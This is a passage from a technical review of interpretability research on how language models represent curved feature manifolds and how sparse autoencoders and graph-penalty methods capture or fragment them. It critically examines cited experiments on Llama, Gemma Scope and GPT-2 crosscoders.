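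A plot also cannot show that the model uses the extra dimensions, but they may still be useful even though smoothness explains their origin. Modell and colleagues suggest that a curve may bend through several dimensions because this lets later layers compute more functions with simple linear operations. In the chain of five points, for example, suppose a later layer has to pick out the middle point by taking a weighted sum of the coordinates and applying a threshold. The k = 1 coordinate alone is not enough, because the middle point's value lies between the others. With the k = 2 coordinate, a threshold of −0.5 works, because only the middle point is below it.

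Karkada and colleagues prove that a linear probe can recover a position more accurately as it gains access to more waves, but this doesn't show that the network uses the waves. Word embedding models produce the same waves without any later layers to read them, so we can explain why the waves exist without assuming they are useful to later layers. A larger model could still learn to use the waves, and Gurnee and colleagues report that a language model uses a curved representation to decide when to break a line.

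Removing one of the waves from the activations would directly test whether the model uses it. If the model uses the k = 2 wave to recognise the middle of a sequence, removing that wave should impair its answers about the middle more than its answers about which of two items comes first.

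## Why sums of features break the single-manifold picture

Researchers found the rings and timelines in the previous section among items chosen to differ in one respect, such as the month or the year. An activation from ordinary text combines many features. The activation at the end of "We met on a Monday in June", for example, may contain a weekday, a month, a tense and a topic. Classical manifold learning assumes that each data point lies on one manifold. If an activation is instead a sum of points from several manifolds, its nearest neighbours are activations with a similar combination of features, so a graph built from neighbours describes the combinations rather than the separate features.

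### The additive mixture of manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues write an activation as

x = Σᵢ mᵢ

where the sum runs over the few features present in the input, and mᵢ is a point on the manifold of feature i. They call this the additive mixture of manifolds. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, each mᵢ is a direction multiplied by a strength, and the model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. More generally, a manifold may curve, but it stays within a subspace of few dimensions. A ring, for instance, needs only one coordinate, the angle, but it spans a plane.

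Some older methods handle data with several manifolds. Subspace clustering, for example, sorts data points into groups, one for each subspace. But in an additive mixture, a point belongs to several manifolds at once, so no single group is correct. Bhalla and colleagues therefore group SAE latents instead of data points. They use the additive mixture as a working model and do not claim that networks satisfy it exactly.

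### Seven weekdays and twelve months

Suppose a model places the seven weekdays evenly on a ring and the twelve months evenly on another ring in a perpendicular plane, both of radius 1. The activation for "Monday in June" is Monday's point plus June's point. The 7 + 12 = 19 points on the rings combine into 7 × 12 = 84 sums, and the activations lie only at these sums. The table gives some distances from "Monday in June".

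| Position | Distance |
|---|---|
| Monday in July | 0.52 |
| Tuesday in June | 0.87 |
| Tuesday in July | 1.01 |
| Thursday in June | 1.95 |
| Monday in December | 2.00 |

In activation space, two Mondays half a year apart are further from each other than a Monday and a Thursday in the same month, so distance measures neither weekday nor month.

If an analyst joins each position to its two nearest neighbours, the graph splits into seven separate rings, one for each weekday. If the analyst then labels "Monday in June" with its month and spreads the label as in the harmonic solution, the label wrongly reaches "Monday in July" and never reaches "Tuesday in June", which should have it.

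With four neighbours per position, the graph is connected, and its slowest eigenvectors separate the two features. The slowest pair follows the months and the next pair follows the weekdays. So the old methods can handle a few features if the data contain every combination of values. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of features. If each activation contains 4 of 48 possible features, and each feature has ten distinguishable values, there are 480 values but about 1.9 billion joint positions, more than any realistic dataset would cover.

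### Why landmarks miss both rings

Some featurizers represent data by landmarks, which are learned points in activation space, and reconstruct each activation as a weighted average of nearby landmarks. Bhalla and colleagues prove that if the landmarks cover the joint positions, they cannot also lie close to the separate manifolds.

Let M₁ and M₂ be two manifolds in perpendicular subspaces. Suppose that every landmark is within ε of some sum m₁ + m₂, and that every such sum has a landmark within ε. The distance from any landmark P to M₁ then satisfies

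distance(P, M₁) ≥ min ‖m₂‖ − ε

where the minimum is over all points m₂ on M₂. To prove this, write P as m₁ + m₂ + r, where the error r has length at most ε. No point of M₁ has any component in the subspace of M₂, but P has the component m₂ plus part of r. That component has length at least ‖m₂‖ − ε, and it counts in full towards the distance.

In the calendar example with ε = 0.1, every landmark is at least 0.9 from the ring of weekdays. Neighbouring weekdays are only 0.87 apart, so Tuesday's point is closer to Monday's than any landmark is. Averaging landmarks does not help. The midpoint between "Monday in June" and "Thursday in December" has a month component of zero, which is the centre of the ring of months and corresponds to no month.

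The lemma requires perpendicular subspaces and a second feature that is never zero. Real features overlap in superposition and are often absent, so the exact bound may not hold for them. Labels or fixed prompts can also restore the single-manifold picture for one chosen feature. With labels, an analyst can average all twelve "Monday" activations, which cancels the months and leaves Monday's point. If every prompt uses the same month, the month only shifts the ring of weekdays by a constant. Most of the evidence below about real models relies on one of these two methods.

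### What each kind of latent can respond to

An SAE avoids the problem with landmarks because it adds up decoder directions with separate strengths, so it can change the weekday latents without changing the month latents. However, its encoder makes its own assumptions. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives them for several designs and studies the region of activation space in which a given latent is active.

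In a standard SAE, latent j is active when wⱼ·x + bⱼ is positive, where wⱼ is its encoder direction and bⱼ is its bias. Under this ReLU rule, the inputs that activate the latent form a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. The same is true in a JumpReLU SAE, which sets latent activations below a threshold to zero. For one latent to respond to a concept and nothing else, a flat boundary must separate that concept from all the others.

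In a TopK SAE, which keeps the k strongest latents, latent j is active when fewer than k other latents have a larger wᵢ·x. Doubling x doubles all of these values and leaves their order unchanged, so the region where latent j is active is made of wedges that meet at the origin, or at a learned offset. The latent can therefore distinguish concepts by angle but not by distance from that point.

To test the predictions, Hindupur and colleagues placed six clusters of points in a plane at intervals of 60 degrees, alternately at distances 1 and 3 from the origin. The near clusters lie inside the triangle formed by the far ones, so any half-plane that contains a near cluster also contains a far one. They scored each latent with F1, which is 1 if the latent is active on every point of a cluster and on no other points. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a far cluster but no more than 0.5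 on a near one. TopK latents also scored poorly on the near cluster. The SAEs had similar reconstruction errors, so an analyst could not have detected the problem from those errors.

TopK's second limitation is that it uses the same number of latents for every input. On five synthetic clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions, it explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. The other designs used more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters.

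Hindupur and colleagues then built SpaDE, an SAE that activates latents according to the distance from learned landmarks, and it scored 1 on both the near and the far cluster. But every point in this test belonged to exactly one cluster, and the researchers acknowledge that they studied only mutually exclusive concepts. The lemma applies to SpaDE. When Bhalla and colleagues trained it on a language model, it explained about 62 per cent of the variance, compared with 84 per cent or more for the SAEs built on directions. This fits the lemma, although differences in training could also explain the gap.

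### Capture, shattering and dilution

Even an SAE that adds up directions may represent a manifold in a form that is hard to recognise. Bhalla and colleagues say that an SAE captures a manifold M if a small, fixed group G of latents can reconstruct all of it:

‖x − Σⱼ zⱼ(x)dⱼ‖ ≤ ε for every x on M

The sum runs over the latents in G, which can have at most k members, where k is the number of dimensions the manifold spans. For a ring, k is 2.

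They also prove that an SAE captures a manifold if k of its decoder directions span the manifold's subspace exactly, the reconstruction error is low, and μ < 1/(2k − 1), where μ is the largest absolute inner product between any two decoder directions. The last requirement is strict. For a ring (k = 2), no two of the SAE's many thousands of directions may have an absolute inner product of 1/3 or more.

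The theorem is about an idealised procedure that can give latents negative strengths. A standard SAE cannot do this, so two of its latents can reach only a wedge of the plane. Leaving biases aside, covering a ring centred on the origin takes at least three directions. Among any three directions in a plane, two have an inner product of at least 0.5 in absolute value, which breaks the theorem's condition. The theorem therefore shows what a good set of directions would make possible, but gives little reason to expect capture from the SAEs researchers use.

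An SAE that does not capture a manifold may tile it, with different latents covering different parts. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of tiling. In **shattering**, latents cover nearly separate parts and rarely activate together. In **dilution**, several latents are active at each point and the set changes gradually along the manifold, so no small group of latents covers the whole manifold. For the ring of weekdays, shattering might use seven latents, one for each day, while dilution might use twenty, with four or five active on each day.

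All three can reconstruct the activations well, but they affect what an analyst sees in a single latent. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives the example of a temperature scale in a language model. A latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end, and a latent about extreme heat is active at the other. Both labels may be accurate, but an analyst can't tell from either one that the model has a continuous scale.

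### A benchmark with known manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues first tested these ideas on artificial data. They used eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments, with six versions of each. They rescaled these 48 manifolds to the same average size and placed each in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Every data point was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a little noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million such points, with k ranging from 3 to 25.

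To measure capture, they selected the few latents whose decoder directions best explained each manifold's true contribution to the data. They then computed all the latents' strengths from the full sum, kept only those of the selected latents, and measured how much of the true contribution these strengths reconstructed.

Capture was best near k = 4. With fewer active latents the manifolds shattered, and with many more they became diluted. Four of these manifolds together span about ten dimensions on average, so capturing all four would take about ten active latents. The best setting therefore cannot have captured everything and is probably a compromise. In a similar test in *Structuring Sparsity*, a TopK SAE recovered only about 53 per cent of each feature's variance.

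The benchmark shows that an SAE can fragment smooth manifolds even when the additive model is exactly true and the features occur independently. Finding many narrow latents therefore does not establish that the network has many separate features.

### Sparse autoencoders on a language model

The researchers then studied layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta whose activations have 4,096 dimensions. The true manifolds there are unknown, so they chose and labelled nine concepts, including temperature, age, colour, the day of the week, the year and sentence length. For most concepts, they filled in a template, such as "They are {age} years old", and recorded the activation at the last token.

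Principal component analysis of these activations showed a ring of days, a helix of years and a curved surface of colours. Finding these shapes does not show that the model uses them, so the researchers also moved activations along the curves. They divided the temperature prompts into bins, averaged the activations in each bin, and interpolated between neighbouring averages. They then added the resulting shift to the activation of one base prompt and tracked the model's probabilities for seven words from "freezing" to "burning".

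The probabilities changed smoothly and in the expected order, and the researchers report similar results for other concepts. This is good evidence that later layers respond to position along the curve, which unlabelled activations cannot establish. It is weaker evidence that the bend matters. Comparing this path with a straight one from the coldest average to the hottest would test that. The experiment used labels and principal components rather than an SAE, so it is evidence for the curves but not for any particular set of latents.

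To see how SAEs represent the curves, Bhalla and colleagues trained five designs on 500 million tokens of text:

- a standard SAE with the L1 penalty
- JumpReLU
- TopK
- BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest latents across a batch of activations
- Matryoshka, which trains nested groups of latents

The SAEs had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and the main analysis kept the SAEs that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. None of the designs produced compact capture. Reconstruction of each manifold improved as the researchers included more latents, and levelled off only when the latents far outnumbered the dimensions the manifold spans. An SAE may need up to twice as many latents as dimensions because strengths cannot be negative, but the researchers also found many overlapping latents, which is typical of dilution.

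Individual latents covered limited stretches of a curve, sometimes several separate ones. For years, some latents carried information about the decade, while others responded to the last digit and so became active every ten years. The last-digit latents may reflect a separate feature for the digit, in which case the helix of years could itself be a sum of features.

Each SAE's design also affected the weekday results. The researchers sampled points around the ring and coloured each one by its strongest latent. The boundaries between colours followed the pattern Hindupur and colleagues had predicted, with angular wedges for TopK and flat cuts for the L1 design. Where one latent takes over from the next therefore depends partly on the encoder, so an analyst should not read it as a boundary in the model's representation of the week.

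### Grouping latents by how they activate together

All of these measurements on Llama require someone to name the concept first. To find manifolds without labels, Bhalla and colleagues look for groups of latents that represent a manifold together. They record only whether each latent is active (sᵢ = 1) or inactive (sᵢ = −1), and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

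p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The first sum runs over pairs of latents and the second over single latents. hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how latents i and j depend on each other given the states of all other latents. If Jᵢⱼ is 0.5, for instance, the two latents are about 2.7 times as likely to be in the same state as in opposite states, other things being equal. Latents for "snow" and "ski" may correlate because both accompany a latent for winter, but their coupling can still be zero.

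The signs of the couplings indicate how the SAE represents the manifold. Captured manifolds have positive couplings, because the same latents are active together everywhere on the manifold. Shattered manifolds have negative couplings, because each latent excludes the others. Diluted manifolds have a mixture. The method therefore groups latents by the size of their couplings, regardless of sign, and then checks whether each group's activity is low-dimensional.

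The researchers compared Ising couplings with four other measures of similarity. They used labels to choose the three best latents for each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature), then tested which measures separated the three groups. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation, the probability that one latent is active given that another is, separated them best. Neither correlation between activation strengths nor similarity between decoder directions recovered the groups.

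Decoder similarity failed because two latents that capture a ring can be perpendicular, and latents for nearly opposite weekdays point in nearly opposite directions. But the test had only nine latents, and conditional co-activation, a much simpler method, did about as well as the Ising model.

When the researchers applied the method to a BatchTopK SAE without labels, it found groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group they had not looked for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. This is the only result on Llama for which the researchers did not choose the concept in advance. They still had to recognise and name what the group represents, and they treat the method as a way to generate hypotheses. They describe grouping latents after training as unreliable because many latents respond to more than one thing.

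Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tried correlations and an Ising-style analysis on SAEs trained on vision models "without great success". On their artificial benchmark, single latents recovered an average of 0.36 of a feature's variance (R²), and groups based on partial correlations, which control for the other latents, recovered 0.65. When features tended to occur together, the score for these groups fell to 0.59, and the score for a second grouping method fell from 0.60 to 0.41. This is a serious problem for real text, where many concepts occur together. Couplings remove indirect dependence, but they do not show whether two latents depend on each other because they share a manifold or because their topics occur together.

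Other researchers build the structure into the featurizer instead. Some use groups of directions, while Dooms and Gauderis (2025) use quadratic latents in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*. However, Chang and Krutsylo (2026) point out in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* that grouping directions does not by itself ensure that each concept ends up in one group.

### Different latents, similar geometry

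Bhalla and colleagues also asked whether different SAEs find the same thing. They looked for the best overall match between the latents of one SAE and those of another, comparing them in three ways. Decoder directions matched poorly. Activity on random text matched slightly better, but still without clear alignment. Alignment was strong when they used only activations from one labelled manifold.

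They conclude that the SAEs share the manifold's geometry but not individual latents. This fits their suggestion that each training run produces one of several valid descriptions.

This agreement is less surprising given that all the SAEs reconstruct the same activations fairly accurately. Bhalla and colleagues note that good reconstruction necessarily preserves the geometry. Two accurate maps of a coastline will show the same shape even if they divide it into different regions. The result is good evidence that the rings and curves already exist in the activations and that the SAEs did not impose them. But it does not show that an SAE would help an analyst find them, because the researchers needed labels to select the activations on each manifold.

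### Does a larger SAE find more features?

Tiling also affects what researchers gain from a larger SAE. If any number of latents can tile a common manifold, extra latents may divide that manifold more finely instead of representing rarer features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) analyses this as a problem of allocating latents.

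They assume that each latent serves one feature and that features lie in perpendicular subspaces. If feature i occurs with probability pᵢ and has nᵢ latents, the expected loss is

Σ pᵢL(nᵢ)

where L(n) is the loss on a feature with n latents. For a feature that is simply present or absent, one latent is enough and a second brings no improvement. An SAE with N latents therefore learns the N most common features. For a manifold, the loss may keep falling as latents are added.

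Suppose L(n) is proportional to n^(−β), and the i-th most common feature has a probability proportional to i^(−(1+α)). If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, N. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, increasing the number of latents tenfold increases the number of features found only fivefold. A single manifold can cause this. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

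Whether this happens in practice depends on the shape of real manifolds. In tests on artificial data, the loss on a circle kept falling as the SAE grew to dozens of latents. For spheres of higher dimension, it was still falling at 10,000 latents. But when the distance from the origin also varied, the loss for a feature spanning d dimensions stopped improving at about 2d latents, one for each direction along each axis. A ring of varying radius would need only about four. Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic and call it probably the strongest argument against the problem.

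They could not determine which case applies to real networks. They tried to estimate α from how often latents activate in Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 models. On a logarithmic plot of frequency against rank, the slopes were −0.57 and −0.74, which they took to imply an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But by their own formula the slope equals −(1 + α), which would make α negative, so this estimate does not show which case applies.

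A more direct check is to look for latents with almost identical decoder directions, which very fine tiling would produce. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, only between 10 and 100 latents had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour, and in the one SAE that the researchers examined, none of those neighbours was ever active. Many more latents had close neighbours in an SAE trained on the image network InceptionV1, though these may just be duplicates.

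The language-model result is evidence against thousands of latents crowding onto one curve, but it is compatible with the dilution that Bhalla and colleagues found. Twelve latents spread evenly around a ring each have a cosine similarity of only 0.87 with their nearest neighbours, so this check would miss them.

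## Graph penalties on hidden layers and sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders can split a curved feature among many latents, and grouping those latents after training is unreliable. Some researchers therefore encode the relations they expect in the training objective, using the Laplacian penalty from semi-supervised learning. Those earlier methods gave each input a single score, so the graph could only connect inputs. A hidden layer produces many activations for each input, so the graph can connect either inputs or units.

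Suppose Z is a matrix with one row for each input and one column for each latent. A graph over inputs gives a row penalty, and a graph over latents gives a column penalty:

row penalty = ½ Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ ‖rowᵢ − rowⱼ‖²

column penalty = ½ Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ ‖columnᵢ − columnⱼ‖²

If an edge joins two sentences about snow, the row penalty favours giving both sentences the same strength on each latent. If an edge joins a latent for snow and a latent for skiing, the column penalty favours giving both latents the same strength on each sentence, even one that mentions snow but not skiing.

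The row penalty depends only on distances between rows, and rotating the axes of the hidden layer leaves those distances unchanged. A graph over inputs can therefore affect which inputs have similar representations, but it can't give a single unit a meaning without a further assumption, such as sparsity.

### Neighbouring inputs in a hidden layer

In *Deep Learning via Semi-Supervised Embedding*, Weston, Ratle and Collobert (2008) added a row penalty to the training of neural network classifiers. They applied it to the network's output, to a hidden layer, or to an extra output layer that shared the network's early layers. Edges joined each input to its nearest neighbours (ten in the smaller experiments). For sequences such as video, they suggested joining consecutive frames, which are easy to collect and likely to have the same label.

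The harmonic solution fixes the scores of labelled points, which stops every score from becoming equal. Nothing fixes a hidden layer in this way. Weston and colleagues note that without labels, the penalty alone would collapse all examples to one point. Laplacian eigenmaps, an earlier method for plotting data in a few dimensions, avoids this by requiring the coordinates to have a fixed variance and to be uncorrelated. Such constraints are awkward to impose while training a network, so Weston and colleagues instead pushed unrelated inputs apart. For a pair of inputs with hidden vectors zᵢ and zⱼ, the loss is

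‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² if they are neighbours

max(0, m − ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²) if they are not

With m = 1, a pair of unrelated inputs adds 0.6 to the loss if their squared distance is 0.4, and nothing if it is above 1. The researchers treated randomly chosen pairs of unlabelled examples as unrelated. On images of the ten digits, about one such pair in ten shows the same digit, so the method wrongly pushes some pairs apart.

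The table gives error rates in per cent on handwritten digits.

| Network and labels | No penalty | Penalty on output | Penalty on a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, 100 labels | 25.81 | 17.05 | 16.86 |
| Two layers, 3,000 labels | 6.04 | 3.59 | 6.02 |
| Convolutional, 100 labels | 22.98 | 11.73 | 7.75 |
| Convolutional, 3,000 labels | 3.35 | 2.28 | 1.83 |

The gains are large when labels are scarce, but they depend on where the penalty is applied. In the two-layer network, penalising the first hidden layer stopped helping once there were 3,000 labels. In the convolutional network, whose layers detect local patterns in an image, penalising the fifth layer worked better than penalising the output. The penalty also made very deep networks trainable. With 15 layers and 100 labels, the error fell from 47.7 to 9.3 per cent when every layer had its own extra output.

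In an experiment on text, Weston and colleagues tried to identify each word's role in a sentence, such as who did what to whom. They treated all windows of text from Wikipedia as neighbours of one another, and made non-neighbours by replacing a window's middle word with a random one. This reduced the error from 18.40 to 14.55 per cent. Because every real window was a neighbour of every other, the graph itself contained almost no information, and the improvement must have come from the contrast with corrupted text.

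All these tests measure accuracy on labels that were not used to build the graph, so they are good evidence that the penalty helped. They do not show that the hidden units became easier to interpret, and the researchers did not claim this.

### Neighbouring inputs in a sparse code

Sparse coding is closer to an SAE because it also reconstructs each input as a sum of a few learned directions, but it finds their strengths by solving a separate problem for each input instead of using an encoder. A small change in the input can then activate a quite different set of directions. To reduce this instability in descriptions of small image regions, *Local Features Are Not Lonely* (Gao et al., 2010) joins similar regions in a nearest-neighbour graph and adds the Laplacian penalty, which encourages similar regions to get similar codes.

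*Graph regularized sparse coding for image representation* (Zheng, Bu and colleagues, 2011) used the same kind of penalty with whole images as the nodes. Its objective combines the reconstruction error, an L1 penalty on the strengths, and the row penalty. *Image Representation Learning Using Graph Regularized Auto-Encoders* (2013) applied the idea to autoencoders. It also distinguishes graphs computed from the data from graphs built with human knowledge, such as links between consecutive video frames.

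The reconstruction error now prevents collapse, because identical codes would produce identical reconstructions of different images. But it does not prevent some blurring. Suppose two neighbouring inputs have true strengths 4 and 0 on one direction, and the analyst minimises

(4 − z₁)² + (0 − z₂)² + λ(z₁ − z₂)²

The solution leaves the sum of the strengths unchanged and divides their difference by 1 + 2λ. With λ = 1, the strengths become 2.67 and 1.33, so the code for an input that does not contain the feature now has a nonzero value for it. An L1 penalty could bring the smaller value back to zero, depending on the relative weights of the two penalties.

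This matters for activations that combine several features. In the calendar example, where neighbouring months are closer together than neighbouring weekdays, a nearest-neighbour graph would smooth the months first, even if the analyst wanted to smooth the weekdays.

### Neighbouring neurons

*Interpretable Neuron Structuring with Graph Spectral Regularization* (Tong, van Dijk and colleagues, 2018) defines the graph over neurons instead of inputs. Its column penalty makes connected neurons respond similarly to the same input. The aim is to make a layer readable as a map, like the brain, where neighbouring regions often have related functions.

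In one experiment, Tong and colleagues arranged 64 neurons of a digit classifier in an 8 × 8 grid and joined adjacent neurons. After training with convolutional layers added after the grid, each digit activated its own region. A 9 that the network misclassified as a 7 activated much of the region for 7. This makes the layer easier to inspect, but the researchers chose the grid. In an ordinary fully connected layer, exchanging two neurons along with their weights doesn't change what the network computes, so the neurons have no natural positions. Tong and colleagues compare the method to rearranging activations to make them spatially coherent.

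Imposing an arrangement is reasonable when the aim is to train a new network that people can read, but it is a problem if an analyst presents the arrangement as a discovery about a network someone else trained.

Another experiment used a capsule network that represented each of the ten digits with a vector of 16 numbers. In a standard capsule network, changing the number in a given position has a different effect for each digit. Tong and colleagues used the graph penalty to link the ten numbers in each position, and one position then controlled line thickness for all ten digits. The penalty ensured that the digits would share an order, but it did not specify line thickness as a shared property, so that part of the result is informative about the images.

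The researchers also built the graph from the network itself. They first trained the network without a penalty, then joined neurons with similar activations, trained further with the resulting graph, and repeated the last two steps. They describe this as reinforcing existing patterns, but it can also reinforce accidental ones. Suppose the edge weight is exp(−distance²), so two neurons at distance 1 have an edge weight of 0.37. If training with the penalty halves their distance, the weight rises to 0.78 in the next graph, and the pull between them becomes stronger.

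Tong and colleagues tested the procedure on artificial data with a known number of independent binary features. Over 50 trials, the learned graph separated into the correct number of pieces. They then applied it to gene activity in more than 4,000 cells from developing mouse brains. The graph had six pieces. Judging by marker genes, these corresponded to known cell types, and the largest followed the development of neurons. Biologists had identified those markers without the graph, so the match is better evidence that the graph captured real structure than a clear-looking plot would be.

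In another artificial test, the data had three large clusters with two smaller clusters in each, and the researchers supplied a graph of six neurons in three pairs. Each pair learned one large cluster, and each neuron in the pair learned one of the smaller ones. This shows that a suitable graph can organise the layer. The researchers didn't try an unsuitable graph, such as two groups of three, so we don't know whether it would have organised the layer just as neatly.

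The graph penalty improved accuracy no more than a plain L2 penalty, which shrinks all activations and uses no graph. On digits, test accuracy was 97.5 per cent with no penalty and 98.0 per cent with either penalty.

### What keeps latents from becoming identical

If every latent in an SAE had the same strength s on an input, the reconstruction would be s times the sum of all decoder directions. Every reconstruction would then lie on a single line, so the reconstruction error would be large. Tong and colleagues describe this error as a "repulsive force" against this kind of collapse. If the graph has several disconnected pieces, latents in different pieces can also differ without increasing the graph penalty.

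Even with a reconstruction loss, training can lower the graph penalty in two ways without learning the intended relations. It can shrink the activations and lengthen the decoder directions to compensate. Fixing the lengths of the decoder directions prevents this, as it does with the L1 penalty. Latents can also stop activating. Two latents that are zero on every input have identical columns in the activation matrix, so an edge between them adds nothing to the penalty. A low smoothness energy may therefore mean that related latents behave alike, or that many latents are dead.

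### A graph prior in a crosscoder

Li, Panteleev and colleagues applied the penalty to language model features in *From Oragnized Shelves to Layered Catalogs* (July 2025), a post in a series on structured priors for SAEs. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that connects several layers of a network. Their encoder computes latents from the activations at one layer, and their decoder uses these latents to reconstruct the activations at the next.

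They derive the penalty from a variational autoencoder, in which the encoder gives each input a Gaussian distribution over latents, with mean μ and covariance Σ. Training adds the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far this distribution is from the prior. If the prior has mean zero and precision matrix Λ, the divergence is

½[μᵀΛμ + tr(ΛΣ) − log det(ΛΣ)] + constant

When Σ is fixed, only the first term depends on μ. Setting Λ proportional to L + εI, with a small ε, turns that term into the smoothness energy plus a slight pull towards zero. Setting Λ = I gives ½‖μ‖², a plain L2 penalty with no graph. Li and colleagues then train an ordinary encoder that outputs a single value for each latent, and add the graph penalty to its loss.

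The derivation requires a graph over latents, because μ has one entry for each latent. But Li and colleagues built their edges from sentences, using E5, a model that converts text to vectors, to find the 256 nearest neighbours of each sentence. The post does not explain how they turned these into relations between latents. Its pairwise formula compares columns of Z, which are latents, while the matrix formula given as equivalent, tr(ZᵀLZ), requires L to have one row for each sentence.

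Each reading has a problem. If the graph joins sentences, the penalty can act only on neighbours in the same training batch, and Li and colleagues did not use the graph to choose batches. With a million sentences and random batches of 1,000, a sentence would have about 0.25 neighbours in its batch on average. If the code joined latent 17 to latent 42 because sentence 17 resembles sentence 42, the graph over latents would be essentially random.

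They trained three crosscoders on GPT-2's activations for text from *TinyStories*, a collection of simple children's stories. One had an L1 penalty, one the plain Gaussian prior, and one the graph penalty. In reconstructing the activations, the L1 version explained 94.0 per cent of the variance, the graph version 93.5 per cent, and the plain Gaussian version 68.7 per cent.

In the graph version, 84.7 per cent of latents never activated, compared with 92.8 per cent in the L1 version. Li and colleagues concluded that a structured penalty can replace L1 as a source of sparsity. The graph penalty may instead have favoured dead latents for the reason above. They did not report results for a crosscoder with no penalty, so it is unclear how many latents would have died anyway.

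To test whether the latents preserved the graph, each sentence's k nearest neighbours in latent space were compared with its neighbours in the sentence graph. Precision is the share of those k sentences that are also graph neighbours. NDCG, a ranking score, gives more credit for graph neighbours near the top of the list.

| | k = 64 | k = 128 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, L1 penalty | 0.01289 | 0.02350 | 0.05469 |
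| Precision, graph penalty | 0.01340 | 0.02355 | 0.05284 |
| Ranking score, L1 penalty | 0.21274 | 0.17952 | 0.14804 |
| Ranking score, graph penalty | 0.20912 | 0.17677 | 0.14610 |

At k = 64, the graph version found an average of 0.86 true neighbours per sentence and the L1 version found 0.82. At k = 256, the graph version found fewer, 13.5 against 14.0, and its ranking score was lower at every k. The table doesn't give a range over repeated runs, so these differences may be noise. The graph version also has no L1 penalty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding the graph penalty.

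The precision values may even be at chance level. They roughly double each time k doubles, as they would under random retrieval if the true neighbours at each k were the k closest sentences, and they are close to the values expected for random retrieval from about 5,000 sentences. But the post does not give the test set's size, and the ranking scores look too high for random retrieval unless they were computed with a different definition of a true neighbour.

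Li and colleagues attribute the lower ranking scores to the asymmetry of nearest-neighbour relations. They conclude that the penalty "demonstrably aligns latent geometry with the external sentence graph", but the table does not support this.

### Testing against the graph used in training

A large gain would not have been conclusive either, because Li and colleagues used the same sentence graph for both the penalty and the score. This evaluation is circular, since it measures success by the quantity that training optimised. The ring of months in the introduction has the same problem when its neatness is the only evidence for it.

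A circular evaluation can still detect failure. If the latents do not match the graph after training, the penalty may be too weak, the code may be wrong, or the graph may conflict with accurate reconstruction. A good match shows only that the optimisation worked. Here the match barely changed, which suggests the penalty had little effect on the relations it was supposed to preserve.

Testing on new sentences, as Li and colleagues did, helps rule out memorisation of the training data, but the circularity remains if the same text-embedding model defines the neighbours in both sets. A crosscoder could learn to reproduce E5's measure of similarity regardless of how GPT-2 processes the sentences.

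Another approach is to estimate a graph from the latents after training instead of imposing one. The LessWrong post *preliminary results on building graphs from saes* predicts each latent's activity from the others with an L1-penalised regression, and joins latents that help to predict each other. It uses null trials to check for connections that come from the dataset. The regression assumes that each latent depends directly on few others, but the latents were not trained on the resulting graph.

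### The later work on variational priors

Li and colleagues expected a full variational version with the graph as its prior to match or exceed the results of the simpler penalty. In the next part of the series, *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, Baker, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a plain Gaussian prior, without a graph, in a TopK SAE on a one-layer language model. They hoped that random noise in the latents would push features apart and organise them better. Instead, reconstruction was worse, many more latents were dead, and the latents were slightly less interpretable, though they scored somewhat better on some tests of robustness.

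In a later paper with the same title, Baker and Li (2025) found that the released code adds no noise when the variance is fixed, so in that case the method is a TopK SAE with an L2 penalty. When they first compared it with a TopK SAE that had this penalty added directly, the two still differed greatly, which they traced to five details of the code, including how each program set the initial decoder weights. Once all five matched, the difference in explained variance was 0.0003, which was within the variation between training runs.

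The gap was 0.018 before the last two details matched. The graph and L1 crosscoders of Li and colleagues differed by only 0.005 in explained variance. The models are different, so the figures are not directly comparable, but such details could plausibly account for a difference this small. A fair test of a graph penalty has to use the same code and change only the graph.

Baker and Li then turned the noise on and let the encoder learn its size. Explained variance fell from 0.900 to at most 0.351, even after they removed the prior from the loss. The noise was far larger than the gaps between latents near the cut-off, so it largely determined which 256 of the 2,048 latents TopK kept. Two passes over the same token shared about 50 latents, while two random selections would share 32. Since removing the prior recovered only 3.9 per cent of the lost reconstruction quality, replacing it with a graph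 prior would probably not fix this design.

### Smoothing decoder directions for steering

The strongest reported gain from a graph penalty on SAEs comes from work on refusals. In *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering*, Yeon, Cinus and colleagues (2026) add SAE decoder directions to a language model's activations while it runs, so that it refuses harmful requests. A controller with two gates determines how the directions are applied.

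The nodes are neurons in the language model, and edges join neurons that tend to be active together. A decoder direction d has one entry for each neuron, and smoothing it over the graph means penalising dᵀLd, which gives connected neurons similar entries within each direction. For two neurons joined by an edge of weight one, dᵀLd is 0.04 for the direction (0.8, 0.6), 1 for (1, 0) and 1.96 for (0.8, −0.6), although all three have length one. The penalty favours directions that spread over groups of co-active neurons. It does not directly compare one latent with another, and as before, the reconstruction error keeps the directions from becoming the same.

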